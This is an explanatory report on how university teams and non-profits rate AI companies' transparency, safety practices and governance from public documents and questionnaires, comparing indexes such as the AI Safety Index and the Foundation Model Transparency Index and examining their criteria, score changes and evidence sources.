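# Rating AI companies on transparency and governance from public evidence and questionnaires

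## What these reviews are and who produces them

Since 2023, a few university teams, non-profit organisations and individual researchers have rated AI companies on what they reveal about their work and how they govern it. The raters use public evidence, meaning anything they can get without the company's help, such as policies, technical reports, court filings and news stories. Some also send the company a questionnaire, which it may answer fully, partly or not at all.

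Most of these reviews are indexes, which repeatedly score several companies on the same criteria. Each criterion is called an indicator, and a group of related indicators with its own score or grade is called a domain. The AI Safety Index, for example, is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's governance and accountability domain has four indicators. One covers a company's legal structure, and the other three cover whistleblowing, meaning how staff can raise concerns and what protects them if they do.

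### Why outsiders work from documents

Research on AI mostly measures the technology. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that the companies need measuring too, because their decisions and incentives shape the technology. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products run on, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.) To judge those decisions, an outsider would want to know where the training data came from, what testers found before a release, and who could have stopped the release.

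Outsiders can see very little of this. Nearly all the developers are private businesses, and outsiders have no general right to inspect them. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were not publicly traded when Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) appeared, so they owed investors fewer filings than listed companies do. Google and Meta do make such filings, but those filings cover mainly finances. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says that companies control what outsiders learn, apart from what the occasional whistleblower reveals. Its example is the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Companies so rarely publish what they spend on protecting them that the Institute does not try to assess it.

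Several groups can use the information AI companies disclose. Businesses want to know whether they can safely build on a model, and people a system has harmed want to know where to complain. Rishi Bommasani, one of the founders of the Transparency Index, was thinking mainly of regulators. Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that without transparency, regulators cannot even ask the right questions.

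### Disclosure, transparency and accountability

Writers in this field often use "disclosure", "transparency" and "accountability" interchangeably. A disclosure is a piece of information that a company makes available to outsiders. Transparency is how much relevant information outsiders can get about a company's practices, whether those practices are good or bad. Accountability means arrangements that let someone question a company's decisions and impose consequences.

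Under the rules of the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a developer earns a point for publishing what it pays the people who write and label its training examples, even if that is below a living wage, as Stanford HAI explained at the launch. A developer that pays well but publishes nothing doesn't get the point, so anyone who read the score as a measure of good conduct would rank the two employers the wrong way round. Publishing wages also doesn't make a company accountable for them, because it gives nobody the power to change them. Bommasani's defence was that disclosure comes first, and that lawmakers and regulators, who have that power, can then act on the facts. That is reasonable, but it depends on lawmakers and regulators acting.

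Other reviewers try to grade the practice itself. The AI Safety Index has one indicator for whether a whistleblowing policy is public and another for the policy's quality. But the evidence is still mostly what companies choose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

The same problem arises for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) accept that a company with strong safety practices can score lower than one that has weaker practices but documents them more fully. They respond that they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly anyway.

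In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023, and counted silence as zero. That is harder to justify here because only one of the eight was a promise to report to the public, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything about them. Wang and colleagues argued that the promises were public and prominent and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. A reader can accept that argument and still take a zero to mean "no evidence found", which is a much weaker claim than "promise broken".

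### How they differ from model tests and audits

Testing a model means running it and measuring its output, such as how often it states falsehoods or whether it helps with a request for a weapon. A company review examines what the test result doesn't show, which is who in the company saw it and whether anyone could have delayed the release because of it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep the two activities separate in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They opened accounts and tried demos to see the interfaces, but they ran no benchmarks and did not probe how the agents behave.

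The AI Safety Index is partly based on tests of AI models, since its domain on current harms includes scores from several safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that Stanford and other groups run. But the overall grade combines these scores with judgements about governance and disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned business readers that the index does not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

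An audit here means an examination with access to internal records and usually to staff, so the auditor can compare what a company wrote with what it did. Reviewers who work from public evidence mostly cannot do this, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about safety frameworks. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that writes little from a careless one that writes a lot.

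They do give one case of a company breaking a promise. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card (also known as a model card), the document that reports a model's testing and known risks. Outsiders could catch this only because the missing document would have been public. They would not have known if xAI had promised an internal check and skipped it.

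Access to a company helps reviewers judge the quality of its practices as well as the honesty of its claims. Without that access, they may give a company a good score for committing to hire an outside auditor, even if the auditor it chooses has too little expertise or independence to be useful. But an audit needs the company's consent or a law that compels it, whereas anyone can immediately start a review from public documents, cover a dozen rival firms at once and publish everything.

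### From 2023 to 2026

The method is older than its use on AI companies. Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that began at the American think tank New America, published its first Corporate Accountability Index in 2015. It scored internet and telephone companies' public policies on free expression and privacy against fixed indicators, and let each company comment on draft results. Later reviewers of AI companies work in much the same way. The Transparency Index drew some of its indicators from work on social media, where Stanford HAI noted that consumer protection practices were more mature. SaferAI drew on risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. These are older industries with serious dangers, which helps explain why its criteria demand so much of AI companies.

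The first Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in October 2023. A team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton searched for public information on ten companies, scored each on 100 indicators, and sent the draft scores to the companies for rebuttal. For the second edition, in May 2024, the team kept the indicators but asked companies to report on them, and fourteen did. Companies could include facts they had never published, so the Index now led to new disclosures as well as measuring existing ones. For the third edition, in December 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and scored Chinese companies for the first time.

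One smaller project is AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman launched in April 2024 as a scorecard of what AI developers were doing, and should have been doing, about safety. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described it as an unfunded, unaffiliated, one-person project. In May 2025, *I made a new safety scorecard* announced a version rebuilt from scratch. Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining it by September, so its scores should not be taken as current, though the site is still useful as a record of that period.

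SaferAI published its first ratings in 2024, with grades out of five, as *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes. The July 2025 edition, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported, scored 65 criteria from 0 to 100%. The first ratings considered every public document, while the later ones cover only safety frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and might have scored higher for that reason alone.

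The Future of Life Institute's first *AI Safety Index* (2024) appeared on 11 December 2024. A panel of seven experts assessed six companies, which Hardin's *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (2024) listed as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The second edition came out in July 2025. *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, in the Institute's newsletter, presented it together with SaferAI's new ratings. The third edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies. The fourth, in July 2026, added the French developer Mistral, bringing the total to nine.

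Some reviews cover individual products or a single company. The AI Agent Index, which began in 2024, has an entry for each product. Its second edition, from February 2026, covers fewer systems in more depth. The *OpenAI Report Card*, from October 2026, covers only OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let the company restructure.

Governments have their own scheme, in which companies describe themselves. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary reporting system for the code of conduct that the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima AI Process. Nineteen organisations sent in the first reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and Perset and Fialho Esposito later analysed submissions from twenty. The OECD publishes the reports without scoring them. Version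 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched in May, is meant to attract smaller firms. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to another OECD announcement (2026). The next analysis will draw on reports that arrived by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Other reviewers use these reports as evidence, and the AI Safety Index has an indicator for whether a company has filed one.

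The table shows where each review stood in early December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition on 2 December, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still listed the December 2025 paper as the latest. Both groups published editions in December 2025, so readers may want to check for newer ones before citing either.

| Review | Producer | Latest edition | Covers | Criteria | Questionnaire | Form of result |
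|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Summer 2026 (July) | 9 companies | 37 indicators in 6 domains | Yes | Letter grades from an expert panel, with a numerical average |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Wan and colleagues (Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, MIT) | December 2025 | 13 companies | 100 indicators | Yes, as a request for a full report | Score out of 100 |
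| AI Agent Index | Staufer and colleagues (Cambridge, MIT and others) | 2025 edition (February 2026) | 30 products | 45 fields of information | No, but developers could correct entries | Descriptive entries, no score |
| SaferAI ratings | Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Paper of December 2025; ratings site updated by July 2026 | 12 companies in the paper | 65 weighted criteria | No | Percentages |
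| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Scorecard of May 2025; upkeep ended September 2025 | 7 companies | Weighted criteria in categories | No | Percentages |
| White House commitments | Wang and colleagues (Brown, Harvard, Stanford) | 2025, on evidence to the end of 2024 | 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators | No | Percentages |
| Hiroshima Process reporting | OECD | Version 2.0 (May 2026) | Any organisation that volunteers | Questions that follow the G7 code of conduct | The company's answers are the whole report | Published reports, no score |

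These reviews have different producers, but some share evidence, methods or people. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence supplied by SaferAI in its domain on safety frameworks, though its own panel does the grading. The institute's record of companies' safety research builds on AI Lab Watch. Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on the first Transparency Index, which two of the team's four members, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, had helped to make. So if SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both find a company's framework weak, their separate judgements rest on much of the same evidence.

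## Choosing the criteria and the companies

### Turning an idea into indicators

To score a company on transparency, a reviewer first has to break the idea into questions that two people reading the same document would answer the same way. Wan and colleagues do this with 100 indicators that follow a model from its making to its use. Of these, 34 concern inputs such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including what it can do, which risks the company looked for and how it released the model. The other 36 concern use: who uses the model and for what, what the company forbids, and how it handles misuse and security incidents.

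Each indicator is worth one point, so a subject with more indicators counts for more in the total. Twelve concern how a company acquires training data. Only three come under accountability: whether some body reviews the model before release, whether the company publishes a policy to protect whistleblowers, and what it has promised governments. A company that publishes nothing on these three loses only three points out of 100, so anyone comparing companies' governance should use those answers rather than the total.

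Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what an answer must contain and an example of an answer that would pass. For example, the indicator on hardware for the final training run, the long computation that produces the finished model, requires a company to disclose both the type and the amount of hardware. In 2024 Meta answered "16000 NVIDIA A100s", which gives both. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million hours of processor time on H100 chips. This answer fails because it doesn't give the amount of hardware: the hours could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 30,000 running for ten days. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, kept its score with a rougher answer of about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia's and Google's.

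A pass shows only that a company answered, and the answer may be wrong. Only two companies, IBM and Writer, earned the point for disclosing the cost of building a model. IBM said its Granite 3 8B cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Writer, which sells models to businesses, gave a figure of $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues concede that outsiders would find it very difficult to estimate such costs.

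Scorers also assume nothing that a developer has not stated. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, required a developer to name the owner of its hardware even if it thought the answer obvious, so that anyone re-scoring the company would reach the same result. Several companies wanted some indicators marked "not applicable" because of the kind of business they run, but the yes-or-no scoring did not allow it.

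Some critics reject the Index's definition of transparency. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) attacked the first edition soon after it appeared, in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Lambert sees transparency as openness in good faith and argued that the Index had defined it in a way that suits technology companies. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and Meta's flagship models, yet in 2025 none of the three companies scored above 32, because releasing weights earns only one point directly. That may seem perverse to a programmer who wants to run and modify a model, but not to someone who wants to know whose writing went into the training data, since the weights don't reveal it.

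### Mixing disclosure with conduct, test results and policy

The Future of Life Institute set out to grade safety, so the 37 indicators of its AI Safety Index measure several different kinds of thing. Its six domains are:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), on what a company did to test its current models, such as running trials of how far a model helps people cause harm
- current harms (9), which include results from four sets of benchmark tests as well as privacy, watermarking and military use
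- safety frameworks (4), on the quality of the published policy
- existential safety (4), on plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), on legal structure and whistleblowing
- information sharing (10), which runs from publishing a model's standing instructions to lobbying on safety laws, and has one indicator for answering the Institute's own survey and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

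The mixture prevents a company from earning a good grade just by publishing a lot, because poor benchmark results also lower the grade. A pure disclosure index can't distinguish publishing a lot from performing well, and *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a low score on its scorecard of model providers is not evidence of misconduct.

But each kind of indicator has a weakness. Benchmark results don't depend on what the company chooses to write, but they cover only harms that someone has turned into a standard test. One of the Institute's reviewers called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Institute agrees that self-harm linked to chatbots and damage to education are hard to measure and compare. Indicators of conduct are closer to what most readers care about, but the reviewers still learn about most of that conduct from company documents.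 Policy positions are easy to verify but show only what a company says and supports. The Institute found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI conflicted with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

The shortage of evidence also shapes the questions. The Institute can't see how much companies spend on protecting model weights, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks that their models pose. But a company could carefully test whether its model can break into other people's computers and still protect its own badly.

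Readers also benefit from checking a domain's indicators, not just its name. The Institute describes governance and accountability as covering how openly companies share information and how their public messaging fits responsible governance, but it assesses most of this under information sharing.

### How the Transparency Index changed its criteria in 2025

By 2024, some of the Transparency Index's original 100 indicators had become too easy. Bommasani and colleagues found that most developers passed many of them, and admitted that they usually rounded half-points up. They said they might set a higher standard. For the 2025 edition, they kept only 9 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones by rewriting, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones. The Index's advisory board and outside AI researchers reviewed the new set.

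Many of the new rules are stricter. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, and an entry as vague as "text generation" could count as one of them. Now it must list the capabilities it worked to improve in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the finished model behaves. A company that says outsiders can reproduce its tests must publish the code and prompts.

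Other rules became easier to meet. Companies had disclosed nothing on some topics in earlier editions, so the team now asks for only the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of every source. It also gave companies sample answers for the first time. IBM followed the format of the samples in almost every answer, which probably helped it earn its record score of 95.

The most debatable change applies when a developer doesn't have the information requested. A company that trains its model on rented computers, for example, may not know how much electricity they used. It can now get the point by saying so and naming the firm that holds the figure. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company generally gets the point for being clear about the contract. This is fair to the developer, but a point no longer guarantees that the public can find the fact. Writer earned all five points on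 usage data in a year when, according to Wan and colleagues, no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. The new rule probably explains this, since Writer and IBM both said they lacked this information from the businesses that deploy their models.

The remaining changes reflect developments in the industry. New indicators cover synthetic data (training material that other models generate), the protocols that let AI agents work with other software, and companies' internal organisation, including an organisation chart.

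Scores from before and after a revision to an index aren't directly comparable. Revision is still worthwhile, because an index that rewarded "text generation" forever would be useless. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed to the Human Development Index, which was revised several times in the 1990s and 2000s and is still among the most trusted measures in its field.

### Which companies get a score

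For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, four more than the year before. They looked for developers with prominent models and for a range of countries, company types and kinds of model. They left out universities, non-profits and any company that had not released a model that year. Seven companies, all of which had reported on themselves in 2024, agreed to do so again. The team then added six that had not agreed. It chose xAI and Anthropic because their models were among the most advanced, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. The other ten declined or never replied, and were not scored.

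Some companies on the list volunteered, and the team chose the others. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all volunteered. Each counts as much toward the average as Google or OpenAI, regardless of how many people use its models.

Each company's score also rests on a single flagship model. In 2024 the companies picked it themselves, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that a company might pick the model it was most open about. In 2025 the companies chose the model in consultation with the team.

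The Future of Life Institute selects companies first by capability. It used the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on which model's answer they prefer, and looked for companies at or near the top that were still investing heavily. It also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the selection date, which shows how quickly leaderboard rankings can become outdated.

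The regional rule widens the coverage but can't support conclusions about regions. One of the Institute's main findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem, as an American, a Chinese and a European company all received failing grades. But Mistral is the only European company in the index, so its F is weak evidence about European developers in general. Wan and colleagues are more careful, saying that their 13 companies are too few for detailed geographic comparisons.

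The choice of companies can change an average score considerably. The 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index average about 41. The index includes all of the Institute's nine companies except Z.ai, and those eight average about 30.

### Testing the fall from 58 to 41

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 edition with a headline saying that transparency in AI was "on the Decline". The average score had fallen from 58 to 40.69, but Stanford HAI asked readers to keep in mind that the criteria had changed. Later summaries tend to omit such caveats. One in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states only that foundation model transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year".

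The companies covered, the way the team gathered evidence and the indicators all changed between the two editions, as did the companies' behaviour. The effect of changing which companies were covered can be calculated from the published scores. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63. They included that year's highest scorer, a joint project of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, with 85, and its lowest, Adept, with 33. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. Losing the five developers lowered the overall average by 2.6 points, and adding the newcomers lowered it by 8.5. Together, these changes account for about 11 of the 17 points by which the average fell, or nearly two-thirds, and that part of the fall would have happened even if no company had changed anything.

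The other 6 points come from the nine companies with scores in both years, whose average fell from 55.3 to 49.2.

| Company | 2024 model and score | 2025 model and score | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite, 64 | Granite 3.3, 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra-X, 56 | Palmyra X5, 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express, 41 | Nova Premier, 39 | -2 | Company |
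| Anthropic | Claude 3, 51 | Claude 4, 46 | -5 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 47 | Gemini 2.5, 41 | -6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2, 75 | Jamba 1.6, 66 | -9 | Company |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 49 | o3, 35 | -14 | Company |
| Meta | Llama 2, 60 | Llama 4, 31 | -29 | Company |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, 55 | Medium 3, 18 | -37 | Index team |

(One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. The scores in the table are the ones that produce the published average.)

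The way the team gathered evidence explains some of these 6 points, though nobody can tell exactly how much. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own reports and could include facts they had never published. Across that whole edition, such facts added 14.2 points to the average company's score. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not write reports, so the team had to search for what was already public about them. The average for the other seven fell only from 56.0 to 54.1.

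The method doesn't explain all of Mistral's fall. Mistral had switched from a model with public weights to a closed one, and it scored zero on all 34 input indicators. Anthropic also lost its chance to add new facts in its own report, but it discussed the draft scores with the team at length and its score fell by only 5 points. Wan and colleagues also compared companies on six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as a change log, which a search should find even without a company's report. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, so the companies that didn't report seem somewhat less open.

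The effect of the new indicators is the hardest to remove, and it can be large. Companies' average score in the section on capabilities fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, even though 12 of the 13 companies still published tests of what their models can do. The average fell because only seven met the stricter rule on listing capabilities, only two published the code and prompts for their tests, and none met a new indicator on how far the test questions overlap with the training data.

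A fairer comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues examined how companies' answers to those had changed, but they give only examples, not an overall figure. A researcher who needs one could start from the team's public repository, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which holds each indicator's definition and score.

The table contains evidence of a real change that stricter rules can't easily explain. IBM's and Meta's scores were four points apart in 2024 and 64 apart in 2025, though both companies wrote their own reports and faced the same new indicators. A harder test should lower both scores. The new rules may suit IBM better because it sells to businesses, but that alone is unlikely to have widened the gap by 60 points.

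The best evidence of decline, which doesn't depend on scores, is that several companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed a year earlier. AI21 Labs had said that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) and had given figures for energy and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it gave none of these figures. OpenAI no longer named its computing provider, which had been Microsoft Azure, and wrote much less about how it enforces its usage rules. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. It is reasonable to conclude that several leading developers revealed less about their 2025 models than about earlier ones, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

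The rise in the average score from 37 to 58 in the previous edition needs similar care. The indicators were the same in both years, but in 2024 companies reported on themselves for the first time. Without the 14.2 points for newly disclosed information, the 2024 average would have been about 44. The improvement was real, since the disclosures stayed public, but much of it happened because the team asked companies for the information.

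The AI Safety Index has changed its criteria less, with 35 of the 37 indicators in its Summer 2026 edition carried over from Winter 2025. Between the two editions, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, Meta's rose, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud stayed the same. Small changes in grades are still hard to interpret, because the Future of Life Institute added the two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to a single domain, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Each reviewer gives one grade for a whole domain, so outsiders can't recalculate the grades without the new indicators, and can't tell whether OpenAI's drop from C+ to C reflects worse conduct or the wider set of criteria.

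## Collecting and checking public evidence

### Desk research step by step

After choosing the criteria and companies, reviewers look for evidence on each indicator. Most of this work is desk research, which means reading public evidence.

Reviewers start by fixing an evidence cut-off, the date after which new information no longer counts. Without one, the company they checked last would get credit for documents published after they had finished checking its rivals. The AI Agent Index used a cut-off of 31 December 2025. The Future of Life Institute used 3 June 2026 and gave its expert panel the evidence the same day, so the grades it published in July are based on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute discusses both newer models in its introduction, so a reader could wrongly assume that the panel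 had graded them.

Raters next list the sources they will permit. For the six companies that did not report on themselves in 2025, Wan and colleagues used company websites, public code repositories, model cards, research papers and reports to regulators. They excluded news coverage because it might bias the results and the company had not confirmed it. The Future of Life Institute also prefers companies' own documents, but it uses news reports, independent research, and interviews and testimony by company leaders as well. Excluding news suits an index of disclosures, because a fact that a newspaper uncovers against a company's wishes is not a disclosure by the company. The Institute wants to grade conduct, and if it ignored journalism, the companies would control nearly all of its evidence.

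Reviewers then need to search the same way for every company, or the famous ones will get more attention. The Institute says it applied consistent search protocols and standards of evidence. Staufer and colleagues divided the work by topic, so one person handled the same group of questions for all 30 products. If they had divided it by product, a strict reader and a lenient one would have made two similar products look different.

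For each judgement, the reviewer records the passage that supports it. The Institute cites page numbers, such as pages 15–25 of the system card for its evidence on the biological and chemical risks of Claude Opus 4.7. Staufer and colleagues told their annotators to link to the exact text, and to give a timestamp when the source was a video. They also archived every web page they cited, so the evidence stays available if a company later edits or deletes the page.

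The context of a passage also matters, because a test score alone doesn't show whether a company ran the test to assess risk. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find weaknesses in real software. The Institute noted the score but said it was unrelated to risk assessment. Anthropic ran the same test as part of its assessment of cyber risk, and the Institute listed it as such.

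Raters also need to record searches that find nothing. In the AI Agent Index, "None found" means that the annotators found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that the feature does not exist. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the index's 1,350 entries.

Finally, a second person checks the work. Two members of Wan and colleagues' team scored each indicator independently and disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores. For the AI Agent Index, a second annotator reviewed each entry and found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But someone who starts from a colleague's answer is less likely to question it, so independent scoring is probably the better check where a team has the resources.

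### What each kind of source can prove

The value of a source depends on the question. A published whistleblowing policy is enough to show that a company publishes one, but it is among the weakest sources on how the company treats staff who complain. For questions about conduct, a sensible order from strongest to weakest is: findings by courts and regulators, company filings that carry a penalty for false statements, journalism based on documents, first-hand accounts by staff, system cards, and policies. This order is rough, because a system card is often the only source on how a company tested a model.

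Outsiders can sometimes catch a company acting against its published policy. Anthropic states that its web crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, obey robots.txt, a file in which site owners list what automated visitors may read. In their entry for Anthropic's Claude Code, Staufer and colleagues record this statement next to reports of very heavy crawling, some of which appeared to ignore site owners' preferences. They also note that the AI search company Perplexity publishes its crawlers' names, but that the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers with generic names. Outsiders could discover this because crawlers leave traces on other people's servers.

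System cards are better evidence because they tend to be more specific. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 describes a 108-question test about laboratory protocols, which compared the model with 19 people who hold PhDs. Inventing details like these would be risky, since staff could contradict them. But some conclusions in system cards rest on private judgement that nobody outside the company can repeat. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. One reason was that its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its safety framework, had talked to staff, watched them work with the model, and judged that it was not close to replacing senior researchers.

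Reviewers also have to check which model the evidence describes. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, though it described the changes. Much of the Institute's evidence on that model comes from a report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Claims about outside testers need particular care. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards frequently mention such testers only in general terms and give little detail on their methods. Some testers, such as METR and Irregular, publish their own accounts, which are worth checking before relying on the company's summary. Often, though, no further detail is public. HubSpot, which sells business software, names the firm that tried to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results.

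Filings with regulators and courts carry more weight, because a company can face penalties for lying in them. A complaint, however, gives only one side's account. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. In a case against Meta, a jury reached a $375 million finding over children's safety. The Institute's reviewers cited both when they graded current harms, but the jury's finding is stronger evidence because the jury heard both sides. Governments also make untested allegations. The US has accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of supporting the Chinese military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

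The Institute credits investigative journalists with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. Their stories deserve most weight when they quote documents or name their sources, and when the company has had a chance to reply.

Former staff can describe things that no document records, such as whether people felt safe raising concerns. But each saw only part of the company, some left on bad terms, and others may have signed agreements not to criticise it. One of the Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing such an agreement. Where a company does this, a lack of complaints from former staff is poor evidence that it has no problems.

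### Searching with the help of AI

A team of experts needs months to collect more than a thousand pieces of information by hand, so several teams have tried giving part of the search to AI. In the most informative test, by Wan and colleagues, people searched for information on the six companies that had not reported on themselves, while an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 model searched separately for the same information.

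The agent received each indicator's definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. It could run up to ten web searches per indicator, but only on the company's own websites and its pages on code-sharing platforms. It could also read PDF documents in full. It then listed what it had found, with web addresses, and what was still missing. It also scored each indicator, but all the published scores came from people.

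Team members then compared the two searches and marked, for each indicator, whether one had produced more relevant information than the other.

| Company | Indicators (of 100) where the agent missed information that people found | Indicators where the agent found information that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 11 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 8 |
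| Mistral | 6 | 17 |
| xAI | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 8 | 13 |

The last column shows that experts who knew the indicators well still missed something on 13 of them for the average company. The 2023 edition of the Transparency Index relied on human searches alone, so some of its low scores may reflect evidence the team overlooked, although companies could object to their draft scores.

The agent did worst on inputs such as training data and computing power, where it missed information on 2.8 indicators per company and added information on only 0.5. On use, it missed 2.7 and added 8.7. Wan and colleagues think this is because facts about inputs tend to be deep inside a few long documents that need close reading, while facts about use are scattered across many pages. This suggests having people read the technical reports and the agent search help pages and policies.

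The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and in many cases only an expert could tell. A team that uses an agent has to spend some of the time it saves checking the results. The human searchers' mistake was mostly to miss relevant material. Wan and colleagues concluded that agents can help human reviewers but not replace them. That is fair for a 2025 model, though newer ones may well do better.

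The comparison is limited because its judges belonged to the team whose search they were comparing with the agent's, and because nobody knows what both searches missed. Extra information on an indicator also doesn't always change its score. The agent's results for Anthropic were close to the average, although it was built on Anthropic's model, which could have biased its search.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a similar system for model documentation. For each model, the system writes search queries on 23 topics and collects passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Every passage keeps a link to its source, which reviewers need to judge whether a finding is relevant.

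The AI Agent Index relied on AI less. Staufer and colleagues used chatbots with research modes to list 95 candidate products, then chose 30 themselves. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each product, including its price, its developer's legal name, and whether a user can stop the agent mid-task. They described the agent, not the model underneath it, so a safety test of GPT or Claude alone didn't count as a test of a product built on it. When a product was a platform for building agents, they described the most capable agent a customer could easily set up.

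They then screened the entries with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each field, the model searched the web for primary sources about the product, then wrote its own version of the entry with links, a confidence rating and a note of any discrepancies. A person compared the two versions, checked every source and decided whether to change the entry.

GPT-5.2 received the human entry before it searched, so this check was less independent than the search by Wan and colleagues' agent. Staufer and colleagues don't report how many entries they changed. The screening may well have caught errors, but we can't tell from it how much the annotators had missed.

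### Evidence from other languages and legal systems

Reviewers who search only in English will miss some of what Chinese companies publish. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese-speaking author read the material on Alibaba and DeepSeek that was not available in English. Language may also help explain why the agent missed twice as much on Alibaba as on the average company. It can't fully explain the gap, because the agent did about as well on DeepSeek as on Anthropic.

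Two native Chinese speakers reviewed the AI Agent Index's coverage of safety frameworks, including those that exist only in Mandarin. Staufer and colleagues covered only documents in English and Mandarin, and they acknowledge that this may make some developers look less open than they are.

Companies in different countries leave different kinds of evidence, which is a larger problem than translation. American companies often publish voluntary safety commitments, while Chinese companies publish few, and their duties come more from laws and government standards. A reviewer who looks only for published pledges may wrongly conclude that a Chinese company does nothing about safety.

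The Future of Life Institute therefore gave its panel a guide to the Chinese rules relevant to each domain, sorted by how binding they are.

| Kind of rule | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National laws and government rules | Binding, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | Security assessments before launch; labels on AI-generated content |
| Local regulations | Binding, but mostly meant to promote the industry; companies risk losing subsidies | Shenzhen's AI regulations of 2022 |
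| Recommended technical standards | Voluntary on paper, but regulators use them to judge whether companies obey binding rules | The 2025 security standard for generative AI services |
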